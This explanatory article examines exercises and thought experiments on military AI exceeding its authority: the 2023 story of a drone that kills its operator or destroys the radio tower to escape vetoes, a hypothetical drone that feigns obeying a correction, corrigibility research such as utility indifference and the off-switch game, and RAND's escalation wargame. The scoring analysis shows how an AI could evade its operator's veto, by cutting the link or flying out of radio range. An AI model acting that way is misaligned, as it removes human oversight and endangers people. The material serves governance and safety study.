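# Exercises in which military AI exceeds its authority, and what they teach about governing it

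## What these exercises are and what it means for an AI system to exceed its authority

Armed forces, research institutes and universities use invented scenarios to study what might happen when a military artificial intelligence (AI) system does something nobody authorised. Some scenarios are only a few paragraphs long. In others, officers and officials debate how to respond to an unfolding crisis, or a computer program commands imaginary forces while researchers count how often it attacks. The people who run these exercises hope to find weaknesses in weapons, orders and their own habits before a real incident exposes them.

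Since the early 1980s, about 40 militaries have deployed machines that choose when to shoot, Michael Horowitz said in an interview with Jordan Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* (2026). Horowitz oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on such weapons. Most of these machines run on simple, predictable programs. Newer AI systems can take on more loosely defined tasks, which makes it harder to say where their authority ends.

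Suppose a navy sends a drone armed with a missile to patrol a strait. The drone is allowed to find and follow boats, but not to fire.

### How authority reaches a machine

The law of war sets the outermost limit on an AI system's authority. No commander can authorise an attack that this law forbids, so no drone can be given permission for one. States have been discussing at the United Nations how the law applies to autonomous weapons, and one draft provision would ban their use where nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that watches over the law of war, interprets that provision as a way to apply the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks.

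Within the law, permission passes down a chain of command, the line of people through which a government's orders reach the unit that acts. Each person answers to the one above. Much of this permission is given in rules of engagement, which are orders stating when and how force may be used. The US Army's handbook for its lawyers describes the American version in the chapter *Rules of Engagement* (2020). The Secretary of Defense approves a standing set of rules. Commanders lower down may add rules for a region or a mission, but they must report upwards if they tighten rules that the Secretary approved. The rules reflect policy and the needs of the mission as well as the law, so they are often stricter than the law. For example, a government may withhold a weapon it could lawfully use because it does not want to push an opponent into shooting first. In the patrol drone example, this is why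 the drone may not fire.

Two features of the American rules fit people better than machines. Unless a rule restricts them, commanders may generally use any weapon or tactic available, so an officer can read silence as permission. An engineer would be unwise to build a drone that treats silence the same way. The rules also never limit a unit commander's right and duty of self-defence, even against an attack that has not yet begun. Anyone from an admiral to a sailor may have to judge, from all the facts known at the time, whether a boat shows "hostile intent". If the drone's designers copied the self-defence rule into its software, the drone might release the missile just because a boat turned towards it at speed.

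Mission orders narrow the permission further. Air defence crews work with three commands, and an opinion column in The Blaze, *How the United States can take the lead in autonomous warfare* (2026), proposes extending them to autonomous weapons. "Weapons hold" permits fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. "Weapons tight" permits fire at targets positively identified as hostile, and "weapons free" permits fire at anything not positively identified as friendly. The patrol drone's order is stricter than weapons hold because it has no exception for self-defence.

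Technical limits, the last kind, restrict what the machine can do, whatever its orders. A drone that has only a written instruction not to fire can still fire, so a technical limit might keep the missile locked until an operator enters a code. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Pentagon directive on the subject, requires a weapon to finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or seek an operator's input. Where the software runs can also be a limit. OpenAI says that it enforces its rule against directing autonomous weapons partly by keeping its models in data centres and off the weapons themselves, though Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the company's red lines as rather thin.

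An AI system's authorisation is what all of these orders, rules and limits permit it to do. A breach is an action or effect of the system that its authorisation did not cover.

It is not always clear what an authorisation covers. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, imagines a brigade that launches a swarm of drones, which its commander has authorised to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover and the formation no longer exists. Current US definitions do not settle whether the drones may now hunt the tanks one by one. Tan thinks the scattering arguably breaks the link to the human judgement that picked the target.

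### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of military AI often focus on how people supervise a system instead of what it has the authority to do. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts without anyone approving its actions or watching to intervene.

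Official usage is looser than this. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, matches the phrases to the Pentagon's categories in its *Defense Primer* (2026). There, "in the loop" covers any weapon that engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, including fire-and-forget missiles. In an example Horowitz gave Schneider, a pilot launches a missile at what looks like an enemy radar, and after some distance the missile switches on its own sensor, finds a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises the missile after launch, and the radar might be on the roof of a school. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but a person can meet that standard by studying the area, deciding to send the weapon and then leaving it to operate alone.

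Human control can also vary by task within one machine. The patrol drone steers and tracks without anyone approving each turn. If its commander later permits it to fire with an operator's consent, the operator will be out of the loop for tracking but in the loop for shooting.

None of this establishes whether a breach has happened. A weapon with no human in the loop can stay within its authority for its whole service life, and the missile that hits the school had a pilot who chose the target. International definitions don't help much either, because they are based on what a system can do. In September 2026 a UN expert group agreed to describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology *capable* of identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by its human operator. An armed patrol drone with the right software could meet that description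 even while its orders forbid it to shoot. Aurel Sari adds in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that in a network of sensors, computers and weapons, the parts that spot a target, confirm it and fire may change from one moment to the next, so it may not be possible to say in advance which combination is the weapon. It would be just as hard to say in advance which parts need authorisation.

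### Five kinds of breach

The patrol drone, or the people around it, can go beyond what the commander authorised in five ways.

- *Refused order*: the system acts although a human has said no. The operator sends "do not fire", and the drone fires.
- *Wrong target*: a permitted system malfunctions or misidentifies what it strikes. The commander clears the drone to hit one armed boat, and it hits a fishing boat nearby.
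- *Unintended effect*: each step had permission, but the result, such as escalation, is one no commander meant. The drone follows a foreign patrol vessel closely for hours, as it may, and the captain takes this for the start of an attack and opens fire.
- *Loss of control*: the system acts outside any chain of command and nobody can readily stop it. Intruders change the drone's access codes, and it flies on through the strait on patrols that no headquarters ordered.
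- *Mistaken reliance*: people treat an unchecked AI output as if it carried authority. The drone's software marks a boat as hostile, and a duty officer has another ship sink it without checking.

Only the refused order involves a system acting against an instruction. People also apply the phrase "rogue AI", which suggests such disobedience, to exercises that model something else, such as a weapon that misfires or two partly automated forces whose permitted moves together cause a crisis. The label matters because the problems need different remedies. A more reliable stop command would help with a refused order but not with an officer who trusts what the screen shows.

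The term "exceeding authority" also doesn't imply anything about the machine's motives, and different kinds of cases can look the same from outside. If jamming kept the operator's "do not fire" from reaching the drone, the shot counts as a malfunction. An investigator would need the drone's own records to tell whether the instruction arrived.

Newer software makes these distinctions even harder to draw. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, including plans and computer code. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as databases and sensors, and given a memory of earlier steps. It plans, acts, checks the result and tries again until it reaches its goal.

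An agent takes orders in ordinary language, so it has to interpret them. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) gives the example of a commander who says there may be a hostage on one of several trucks and asks which one. Older software could search only for things somebody had programmed in advance. An agent could work out for itself what would count as evidence, redirect cameras to look for it and report a probable answer. Davidovic argues that this moves initiative and interpretation away from people, so human judgement has little effect on that part of the process even though a human still gave the order.

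Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, lists ways in which control over such agents could fail, and several match the breaches above. Small tool uses, each permitted on its own, can together have an unintended and irreversible effect. Less obviously, an agent can accept a correction and then work around it. In Sahoo's hypothetical scenario, eight surveillance drones are watching a river crossing when an enemy feeds them false sensor data, and the commander tells them all to disregard the false target. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere, so it looks obedient on the operator's screen while mostly refusing the order. Sahoo would measure this by dividing the actual change in behaviour by the change the commander intended. Full compliance scores 1, and this drone scores 0.4. The numbers are invented, so they illustrate the measure but do not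 show how often real agents behave this way.

The Congressional Research Service wrote in *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026, updated in April) that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any of the most advanced commercial models in an autonomous weapon. Anthropic, which makes one of them, says that US national security agencies use its models for intelligence analysis and operational planning. Mistaken reliance would arise in that kind of work. After the interview with Horowitz, Schneider thought that generals who trust their dashboards too much are a bigger danger than killer drones.

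Analysts disagree about whether such planning software needs to be authorised as a weapon. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (2026), separate the decision to start an operation, the choice of targets and the use of a weapon. Software that recommends targets belongs to the second stage, and they do not count it as a weapon system because humans decide whether to go ahead. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Defining Autonomy* (2026), would treat the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Horowitz and Kahn's view holds only when humans really do decide, and the duty officer who sank a boat because of a label decided in name only.

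### Why the cases are invented, and what each format can show

Real breaches are rare, and governments keep much of the evidence secret. Even the full US standing rules of engagement are classified secret, so an outsider often cannot tell what a system had permission to do. Staging a breach would be too dangerous, because no navy will let a drone sink a foreign patrol boat to learn how the other side responds. Fictional scenarios avoid all three problems, but their writers decide part of what happens. If the script has the drone fire, the shot is an assumption, and only what people or programs do next can be a finding.

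Technical red-teaming depends least on invention because it tests a real system. A red team is a group assigned to play an opponent or attack a plan or system to find out how it can fail. Here the team might feed the drone's software false radar tracks or ambiguous orders and see whether the missile unlocks. Such tests can find defects in a product. For agents, Sahoo proposes a test in which operators write down what each order means, a red team then plants misleading information around the order, and testers score how far the agent's interpretation differs from the written meaning.

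In a simulation with language models, the AI system is real too, but its surroundings are described in text. Researchers describe a crisis to a model, let it choose the moves of a commander or a weapon, and record what it does. Each complete playthrough is called a run. After many runs, the researchers can report how often that model opened fire when given those instructions.

Wargames put people in the model's place. GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023), from the US government's audit office, describes them as representations of conflict in which players make decisions and respond to the consequences. A wargame has rules, someone records the choices, and the choices may change what happens next. It can show how people respond to a breach. Some designers also randomly vary one feature of the scenario between groups, which researchers call a treatment. For example, they might tell half the teams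 that a human approved the drone's shot and the other half that nobody did, then measure how the teams' responses differ. Staff of the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a US defence research centre, stress that a wargame is neither a simulation nor an exercise with real ships and equipment. The naval magazine Seapower quoted their colleague Yuna Wong warning organisations that hope to validate their plans this way that "wargames can't prove anything". Wong says the point is to see what could go wrong.

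In a tabletop exercise, which is looser, a facilitator reads out developments in an invented crisis, and participants discuss in role what they would do. This format also shows how people respond, and in particular where two officials each assume the other has the power to shut the drone down. Many organisers call both formats wargames, but Phil Pournelle has urged readers of CIMSEC, a forum on maritime security, to use the word more strictly.

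In a thought experiment, one person reasons through an imagined case and asks what would follow, without players or software. This can reveal a possibility that a system's designers overlooked, but it can't show how likely that possibility is. An audience that mistakes the story for a report of a real test will be misled.

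## The 2023 thought experiment of a drone that attacks its operator

On 23 and 24 May 2023 the Royal Aeronautical Society, a professional body for aviation, held a summit in London on the future of combat aircraft and space systems. One of the speakers was Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. He had worked on software that takes over an F-16 fighter to stop it hitting the ground, and was now helping to test F-16s that can dogfight by themselves. In his talk he described a drone that killed its own operator. This was a thought experiment, but within ten days news sites were reporting it as the result of a real simulation.

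### The talk and the correction

Robinson and Bridgewater covered the talk near the end of *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, the Society's own report of the event, under a heading about Skynet, the computer that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Hamilton warned that AI is easy to deceive and finds unexpected ways to reach its goals. As an example, he described a drone ordered to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator giving the final yes or no on each. In training, the drone earned points for destroying sites, so every "no" kept it from earning points. "It killed the operator because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective," Hamilton said. The trainers then took points away for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

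This is a refused order in its purest form, since the drone attacks the very means by which a human says no.

On the evening of Thursday 1 June, Vice News ran the story as a "USAF Simulated Test", and Insider and Fox News used similar headlines. The Vice article drew tens of thousands of interactions on social media within hours, according to a fact-check by the British broadcaster Channel 4. Vice, Insider and Fox News wrongly reported that software had behaved this way in a test, though none of them reported a real death.

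The Society added a notice to its report the next day, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023). Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way, real or simulated. But he stood by the reasoning and said that nobody would need to run the experiment to see that this was "a plausible outcome".

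An Air Force spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, also denied that any such simulation had taken place, and said that reporters appeared to have taken the colonel's comments out of context. Her account is hard to reconcile with Robinson and Bridgewater's quotation of him saying "We were training it in simulation". The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* questioned whether a press office at headquarters would know about an obscure test at Eglin, the Florida base where Hamilton worked. Outsiders can't rule out a test that the press office didn't know about, but Hamilton was the only source for the claim that one took place, and he withdrew it. Full Fact had no details of the thought experiment's origin outside the military.

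### Why the points favour an attack

Hamilton's reasoning can be checked with arithmetic, without a test. Suppose the drone faces ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator vetoes three. If the drone obeys, it destroys seven sites and earns 70 points, but if it removes the veto first, it destroys all ten and earns 100. Software that picks the highest-scoring option will remove the veto, without any malice or wish to survive.

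Now the trainers subtract 50 points for killing the operator. The drone then earns a total of 50 points if it kills the operator, less than the 70 it earns by obeying. But the trainers have set no penalty for cutting the radio link, so the drone can still earn 100 points by doing that.

The drone scores more by removing the operator's veto when the veto blocks more points than the penalty deducts, so each additional refusal makes an attack more rewarding. The operator's three vetoes block 30 points, so a 50-point penalty is enough to deter the drone. If the operator vetoed six sites, the penalty would be too small, because the drone would earn 40 points by obeying and 50 by killing the operator.

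Even a penalty larger than any possible mission score would cover only the acts the trainers had thought of. The drone could still fly behind a ridge where no signal reaches it, or fire before the operator has time to answer. Penalizing the drone for hitting a vetoed site doesn't help either, because once the link is down no veto arrives and no site counts as vetoed.

All of this assumes that the drone may fire without receiving a reply. If it can't fire until it receives a "yes", cutting the link earns it no points, and it scores best by keeping its operator alive and connected. Robinson and Bridgewater wrote that the human gave the final "go/no go", which suggests that the drone needed approval to fire. The War Zone asked how such a drone could then have fired at anyone, and whether it could rewrite its own limits. Hamilton's account doesn't explain this. Even if approval is required, a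 drone that earns points per site would gain from anything that produces a "yes", such as reporting a doubtful site as a certain one.

### Paying the drone for an obeyed veto

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford University, described the same incentive 13 years before Hamilton's talk. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI system at the slightest hint of defection. The threat would not make the system behave, because the system could still defect if it also took control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard.

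His remedy was to make the system indifferent to the explosion. Alex_Altair's entry *Utility Indifference*, on the forum LessWrong, says that in any situation the system's utility (the score it tries to maximise) must be the same whether or not the explosives go off. For the drone, this means giving it 10 points for each veto it obeys, the same as for each site it destroys.

| What the drone does | Points for sites only | With a 50-point penalty for killing the operator | With that penalty and 10 points per obeyed veto |
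|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys three vetoes | 70 | 70 | 100 |
| Kills the operator | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Cuts the radio link | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Obeying now scores the same as cutting the link. If the drone has to use a missile on the tower and so misses one site, obeying scores 100 and cutting the link scores 90. But a small advantage to cutting the link, such as time saved by not waiting for answers, would make that the better choice. The drone also has no reason to repair a link that fails by accident. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, note that Nate Soares and colleagues found this limit in 2015. They wanted an agent that would let people switch it off but otherwise behave as before, and could get only as far as one that was indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

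The reward for a veto must also equal what the drone itself expected to earn from the strike. Suppose the drone has only a 60% chance of hitting a well-defended site, so that attacking it is worth 6 points on average. If every veto earned 10 points, the drone would gain more from a veto than from a strike, and would benefit from making the site look like something the operator would refuse. The correct reward in this case is 6 points.

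The timing of the calculation also matters. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined a naive version that sets the compensatory reward to what the system expects to earn once it has reached the point where a human can press the button. Such a system may still gain by never reaching that point. If the drone expects 80 points on a route within radio range, where enemy fire is heavier, and 100 on a route behind the ridge, out of radio range, then matching the 80 still leaves it 20 points better off behind the ridge. Carey suggests setting the reward to what the system would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether, which here would be 100.

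Armstrong developed the idea further with O'Rourke in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017), which describes several related techniques. In one, called effective disbelief, an agent behaves as if a particular event could never happen. A drone that acted as if no veto would ever come would have no reason to fire a missile to prevent one. These methods work even when nobody fully understands what the agent's rewards imply.

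### Making the drone unsure of its goal

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried to give the machine a positive reason to accept a veto. In their off-switch game, a robot considers an action without knowing its exact value to a human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human's decision. Because the robot's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, whatever they are, it treats a "no" as evidence that the action was bad.

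Suppose the drone's software assigns an 80% chance that a target is a missile site, worth 10 points to the operator, and a 20% chance that it is a clinic with a similar-looking antenna, worth minus 20. Striking at once is worth 8 minus 4, or 4 points on average, and standing down is worth zero. If the drone requests approval and the operator can tell the two apart, only strikes on missile sites go ahead, so requesting approval is worth 8 points on average. The operator's veto avoids an expected loss of 4 points, so a drone built to choose this way would protect the radio link that carries the veto.

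Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general result. With a rational human, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The proof depends on the human choosing for a reason. If vetoes were random, waiting could never beat the better of the other two options. For Hamilton's drone, a veto might as well be random, because the drone's score depends only on destroyed sites, not on the operator's reasons.

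The operator in this example never makes a mistake, but real operators do. If the operator gives the wrong answer a third of the time, asking is worth only 4 points, the same as striking at once, and with any more errors the drone does better by ignoring the operator. The more confident the drone is that the target is a missile site, the fewer errors it takes to make ignoring the operator the better choice. At 99% confidence, an error rate of just over 2% is enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a milder kind of error, in which people go wrong mainly when little is at stake, but find the same pattern. They say, for example, that a self-driving car should not offer an off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later extended the analysis to any pattern of belief and human error.

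A battlefield makes this worse because a drone's software may be confidently wrong, for instance after an enemy has fed it false data. Making the drone doubt everything wouldn't solve the problem, since it would then be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows as the robot has more actions to choose from. They also point out that the robot in their game can get information only from the human. A drone with good cameras might score best by cutting the link to its operator, taking a closer look and then deciding for itself.

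### What the story takes for granted

Hamilton's drone learns only from points, through reinforcement learning, in which software tries many actions and comes to repeat those that score well. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped write its policies on autonomous systems, said in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* that such systems often do surprising things by taking directions literally or finding a loophole in the scoring, but rarely by understanding their situation and turning on whoever controls them. His favourite example is a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game just before the last brick fell, so that it would never lose.

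The drone must also connect the vetoes with a person or a tower. Hamilton said that the system "started realising" this, but it could learn the connection by trial and error if the simulator allowed it. A programmer would have to make the operator and the tower things a missile can destroy, and make the vetoes stop when one of them is hit. Sooner or later a stray missile would hit the tower, raising the score, and training would reinforce the behaviour. A simulator for teaching a drone to recognise missile sites doesn't need these features. In the field, where the drone can't practise on its own tower, it would have to have learned the behaviour in training or work out the plan from general knowledge. Language models have much more of that knowledge, and some have acted in simulations after a human refused permission.

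Finally, the drone must be physically able to strike its own side. The War Zone asked why the designers would merely deduct points for attacking friendly forces when they could block such attacks with a geofence, a boundary in the software that a weapon may not cross. A separate kill switch for the weapons or engines might also have stopped the drone. But designers can omit such safeguards, and the Air Force has sometimes done so. In 2020 it tested AI software aboard a U-2 spy plane and deliberately gave the software no manual override. A spokesman said this was done "to provoke thought and learning in the test environment" (Fortune, 2020).

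Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop he did not think the events could have happened as Hamilton described. He expected the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons to catch any such design. Forever Wars' *The Three Laws of Robotics Will Be Violated Like All Other Laws* found the drone's behaviour easier to believe, because attacking the tower resembles how air forces disrupt an enemy's signals before a bombing run. Hamilton was right that any system that earns points this way has the incentive he described, but he gave much less reason to think that a weapon with all of these flaws would get through design and testing.

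### "What if" work and public trust

Shanahan nevertheless defended the exercise. When he first heard the story, he took it for what officers call a BOGGSAT, a "bunch of guys and gals sitting around a table". He said that working through a "what if" gives people ideas about how to prevent the outcome. The ideas here are fairly concrete, and people can act on them without knowing how likely the attack is: locking the missile until approval arrives, blocking strikes on friendly positions and giving the kill switch its own channel.

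Horowitz, who was at the Pentagon at the time, went further and told DefenseScoop that the thought experiment showed that the department took safety seriously and should increase confidence in the department. But Hamilton had said that the idea came from outside the military, so the department could take credit only for discussing it.

The trouble came from presenting the idea as a test result. An Instagram video posted on 2 June, the day of the correction, claimed that a drone in training "had a mind of its own". *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation* (Tuquero, 2023) rebutted the claim three days later. Improve the News, a site that sets out competing accounts of a story, included one in which the Air Force had "tried to blur the lines" about an attack that was partly real. In the judgement of Shanahan, an experienced officer, some people who already distrusted the military's use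 of AI felt that the story confirmed their worst fears, and the retraction made no difference to them because they thought such an attack could have happened anyway.

The Pentagon has practical reasons to care about this. In Undark's *The Military's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence*, David Danks, a professor of data science and philosophy, says the US military needs people abroad to "respect us and listen to us and trust us" on AI. Shanahan wanted the Air Force to have Hamilton explain to 20 defence reporters how it tests such systems. When DefenseScoop asked to interview Hamilton, a spokesperson instead sent a statement blaming "inaccurate reporting". Mistaking a hypothetical event for a real one can be more dangerous inside a headquarters, where crews have mistaken exercise data for warnings of a real attack.

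The correction can mislead people too. Someone who learns that the test never happened may conclude that the incentive is imaginary as well.

A clear label would have avoided most of this, and another speaker at the same summit used one. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Brown, a US Air Force officer on exchange with the Royal Air Force, had been working on *Stories from the Future*, a series of short tales about future operations meant to inform decision-makers and raise questions about new technology.

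## RAND's 2020 wargame on deterrence between partly automated forces

In 2020, RAND, a US research organisation, described a wargame in which a crisis ended with a missile attack on the Japanese and US fleets. This happened even though no machine turned on its own side, the way Hamilton's drone did to get past a human's refusal.

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) examines how deterrence changes when machines make some of the decisions. Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making the likely harm or risk look too great, and until now people have done this to other people. The lead author was Yuna Wong, the wargamer who warned that such games can't prove anything. She said in an interview, RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), that the team had asked whether machine-speed decisions can make a crisis escalate at machine speed.

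### From a one-ship blockade to a missile attack

The game was set in a future East Asia where China was the dominant power. The United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all sides had AI and autonomous systems. These systems existed only in the scenario, so every "machine" decision was made by people at the table or followed rules that people had written.

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, recounted the game move by move in a December 2020 article. The Chinese side opened by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The US side replied with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, the central AI system that advised Chinese commanders. This had little effect, because China had not modernised its carriers much. The Chinese side then only watched as Japan and the US held a large exercise around the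 Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous.

Next, China's AI directed one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The move bewildered the US side, which saw no point in it, and the blockade failed. The Chinese side then escalated to unrestricted submarine operations, which target civilian shipping. It used AI and ship-launched drones to keep Japanese civilian vessels in port, and an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sank.

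Japan and the US sent forces to hunt the submarines, and the Chinese side shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The allies judged this unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths in the game. Wong's team had speculated beforehand about a world where robots destroy only each other and nobody cares, but she said the deaths "really raised the temperature". The Chinese side retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the fleets around the Senkakus. Some missiles got through and caused casualties, the allies withdrew out of range, and the Chinese side declared victory. The game stopped there, though the US side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

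The allies had allowed their ships' defences to fire without human approval. The Chinese side had handed many battlefield decisions to its AI, and it turned to submarine warfare after the AI's blockade failed. The allies themselves decided to sink the crewed submarine. No machine refused an order, and each side had permitted what its own forces did, but the moves together produced a missile battle that neither side had predicted, so the breach is an unintended effect.

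A more reliable stop command would not have helped much, because neither side saw a reason to send one until people had died. An agreed way to explain what a lone destroyer was doing might have helped more. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) later proposed confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems to avoid incidents that could worsen tensions between the US and China.

### Speed or misunderstanding

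The worry about machine speed predates the game. Leys (2018) argued in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* that combat would come to require reactions faster than any human's. A commander in that position has to give permission in advance, for the situations he or she can foresee. If something unforeseen triggers the weapon, it fires before anyone can reconsider, and the other side's weapons may automatically return fire before anyone can explain what happened.

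RAND lists inadvertent escalation caused by the speed of autonomous systems among the game's results. Wong said that the machines escalated in ways that people did not expect and could not manage. But it is hard to see where speed played a part in the game's moves. A naval exercise, a blockade and a submarine campaign normally take days or weeks, which leaves people plenty of time to communicate. If speed mattered before the final missile attack, it was most likely in the shooting down of the uncrewed aircraft, where software could have fired within seconds.

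The Sasakawa Peace Foundation blames two other things. The US side did not understand what the AI was trying to achieve with one ship, and attacking a machine with nobody aboard seemed like a small step. RAND's overall conclusion covers part of this, since it includes both the speed of machine decisions and the ways they differ from human understanding. The moves in the game fit misunderstanding better than speed as an explanation.

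RAND also sorted autonomous systems by whether they are pure software or machines that move, and by whether they work too fast for people to take part. It gives examples of each kind.

| | Works at machine speed | Slow enough for people to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | Automatic defence against cyberattacks | Advice to commanders |
| Machines that move | Missile defence on ships | Drones that circle while they look for a target |

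The foundation thinks that faster systems are generally more dangerous, and that advice to commanders carries limited risk because a person always makes the decision. Yet the one-ship blockade, which started the trouble, seems to have come from something close to advisory software. The foundation concedes that a person who can't tell why the software recommends a plan may be able to do little except follow it.

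### Who decides and who gets killed

RAND compared forces by whether people or machines make most of the decisions, and by which of the two are mostly on the battlefield. It judged escalation less likely, and mistakes less harmful, when people decide and machines fight. People can stop to consider what an opponent meant, and losing a drone gives them less reason to retaliate than losing a crew. The most dangerous mix is when machines make decisions too quickly for anyone to intervene and people are aboard the ships that get hit. In the game, the allies were close to the safer mix and China was close to the dangerous one.

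The safer mix left the allies reacting while the Chinese side chose when to escalate. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion piece, describes the same dilemma, in which a human review step can be both a safeguard and a disadvantage against an opponent that lets machines act alone.

This comparison is also in some tension with another of RAND's results, that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. An attacker has to be willing to kill people to get past a crewed ship. The allies could bear to lose a few uncrewed aircraft, but that also made the aircraft tempting to shoot at. RAND's reasoning about mixes therefore applies more to what happens after a loss than to how likely the loss is. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a study of how military robots affect decisions to use force, says that the impact of uncrewed forces on leaders'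 readiness to kill remains unclear.

RAND presents its comparison of different mixes of humans and machines as an implication for deterrence, separate from the game's insights. That seems right, because the game could only illustrate the comparison. The two sides differed in their aims, equipment and players as well as in how much they left to machines, so nobody can say which difference caused the escalation.

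The way players used the autonomy settings did come from play. They switched systems between settings during the conflict to signal resolve, presumably because a weapon that fires by itself leaves no chance to reconsider. But a setting inside a ship's computer is invisible from outside. The Chinese side watched the exercise with the autonomous missile defences and still went on to blockade a port.

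RAND expects machines to do even worse with signals meant to calm a crisis. This expectation comes from its reasoning about deterrence, not from the game. The foundation gives the general argument that signals between opponents are subtle and depend on context, which machines may not grasp. For example, a missile launch on any radar screen looks like an attack, but a ship that turns away might be offering to end the fight or moving to a better firing position. Telling the two apart may require knowing what its government said that morning. In the foundation's account of the game, no machine has to make that judgement, though the allied fleets pulled back at the end and the Chinese side took it as a victory.

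### A board game with robot vehicles

Another RAND team, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), studied machine autonomy on a much smaller scale in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*. They changed the rules and combat statistics of a commercial tabletop wargame to include robotic combat vehicles. Players then fought two battles between a US company and a Russian company (a company is a unit of roughly a hundred soldiers or more). According to Wallace and Mills (2021), in *Soggy Boots on Everest and Robotic Warfare*, the game was set in the Baltic states in the 2030s, and the US company attacked Russians in a hidden and protected position.

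In the first battle, US soldiers operated the robots remotely. Each control vehicle could run only two robots, needed a direct line of sight to them, and lost control if the enemy jammed the signal. In the second battle, the robots could move, find targets and fire without human help. According to the journal version by Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), the rules drew partly on the US Army's plans, but the Army did not envisage vehicles that engage targets by themselves.

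The remotely operated vehicles had weaknesses that the enemy could easily exploit and compared badly with both crewed and fully autonomous ones. Players used the robots as armed scouts and often openly as bait.

Wallace and Mills thought this outcome was almost inevitable, since the autonomous vehicles "never failed to do what the players wanted". They worked on Army vehicle programmes and were arguing for fielding robots without waiting for full autonomy, so they had a reason to dislike the result, but their criticism of the rules is sound. A vehicle that never fails to do what its commander wants can't exceed its authority either, so the experiment measured the disadvantages of human control in battle but not the risks of removing it.

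Tarraf and colleagues mainly wanted to show that soldiers and engineers could use such a game to work out realistic requirements for new equipment, and the players did identify limitations that would need fixing before commanders accepted the vehicles. Still, the two RAND studies favor different policies on letting robots fire alone. An army that loses robots whenever the enemy jams its radios will want to allow it, but the deterrence game gives a reason to hesitate that no company commander would see from the battlefield.

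### The players' own beliefs

The main objection to the deterrence game is that the players may have acted out what they already believed about machines. Someone who thinks of AI as fast and reckless will probably play it that way in a game. Wong's team started from the question of machine speed, and the idea was already in print, as in Leys's article.

A later simulation shows how such beliefs can affect play. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a team playing China in a crisis over Taiwan faced a US National Security Council run by AI and another run by people. The team was more willing to act aggressively against the AI council, apparently because its choices seemed aimed at minimising confrontation. Both councils declined to use force to defend two outlying islands, Kinmen and Matsu, but the human council sent ships to run the Chinese blockade and told China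 that an attack on a US satellite was an act of war. The institute warns that the China team consisted of Americans, who may have assumed that Chinese leaders think as they do.

This objection weakens some of RAND's results more than others. The one-ship blockade is very weak evidence about what a real AI system would recommend, because no such system took part. The US side's confusion is better evidence, because real officials would also have to guess the purpose of a strange move. They would also bring their own beliefs about machines, so a wargame should study those beliefs too. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a way to do this. In early 2023, CSIS ran randomised crisis games in which players with at least ten years' national security experience had different amounts of information about a rival's use of AI.

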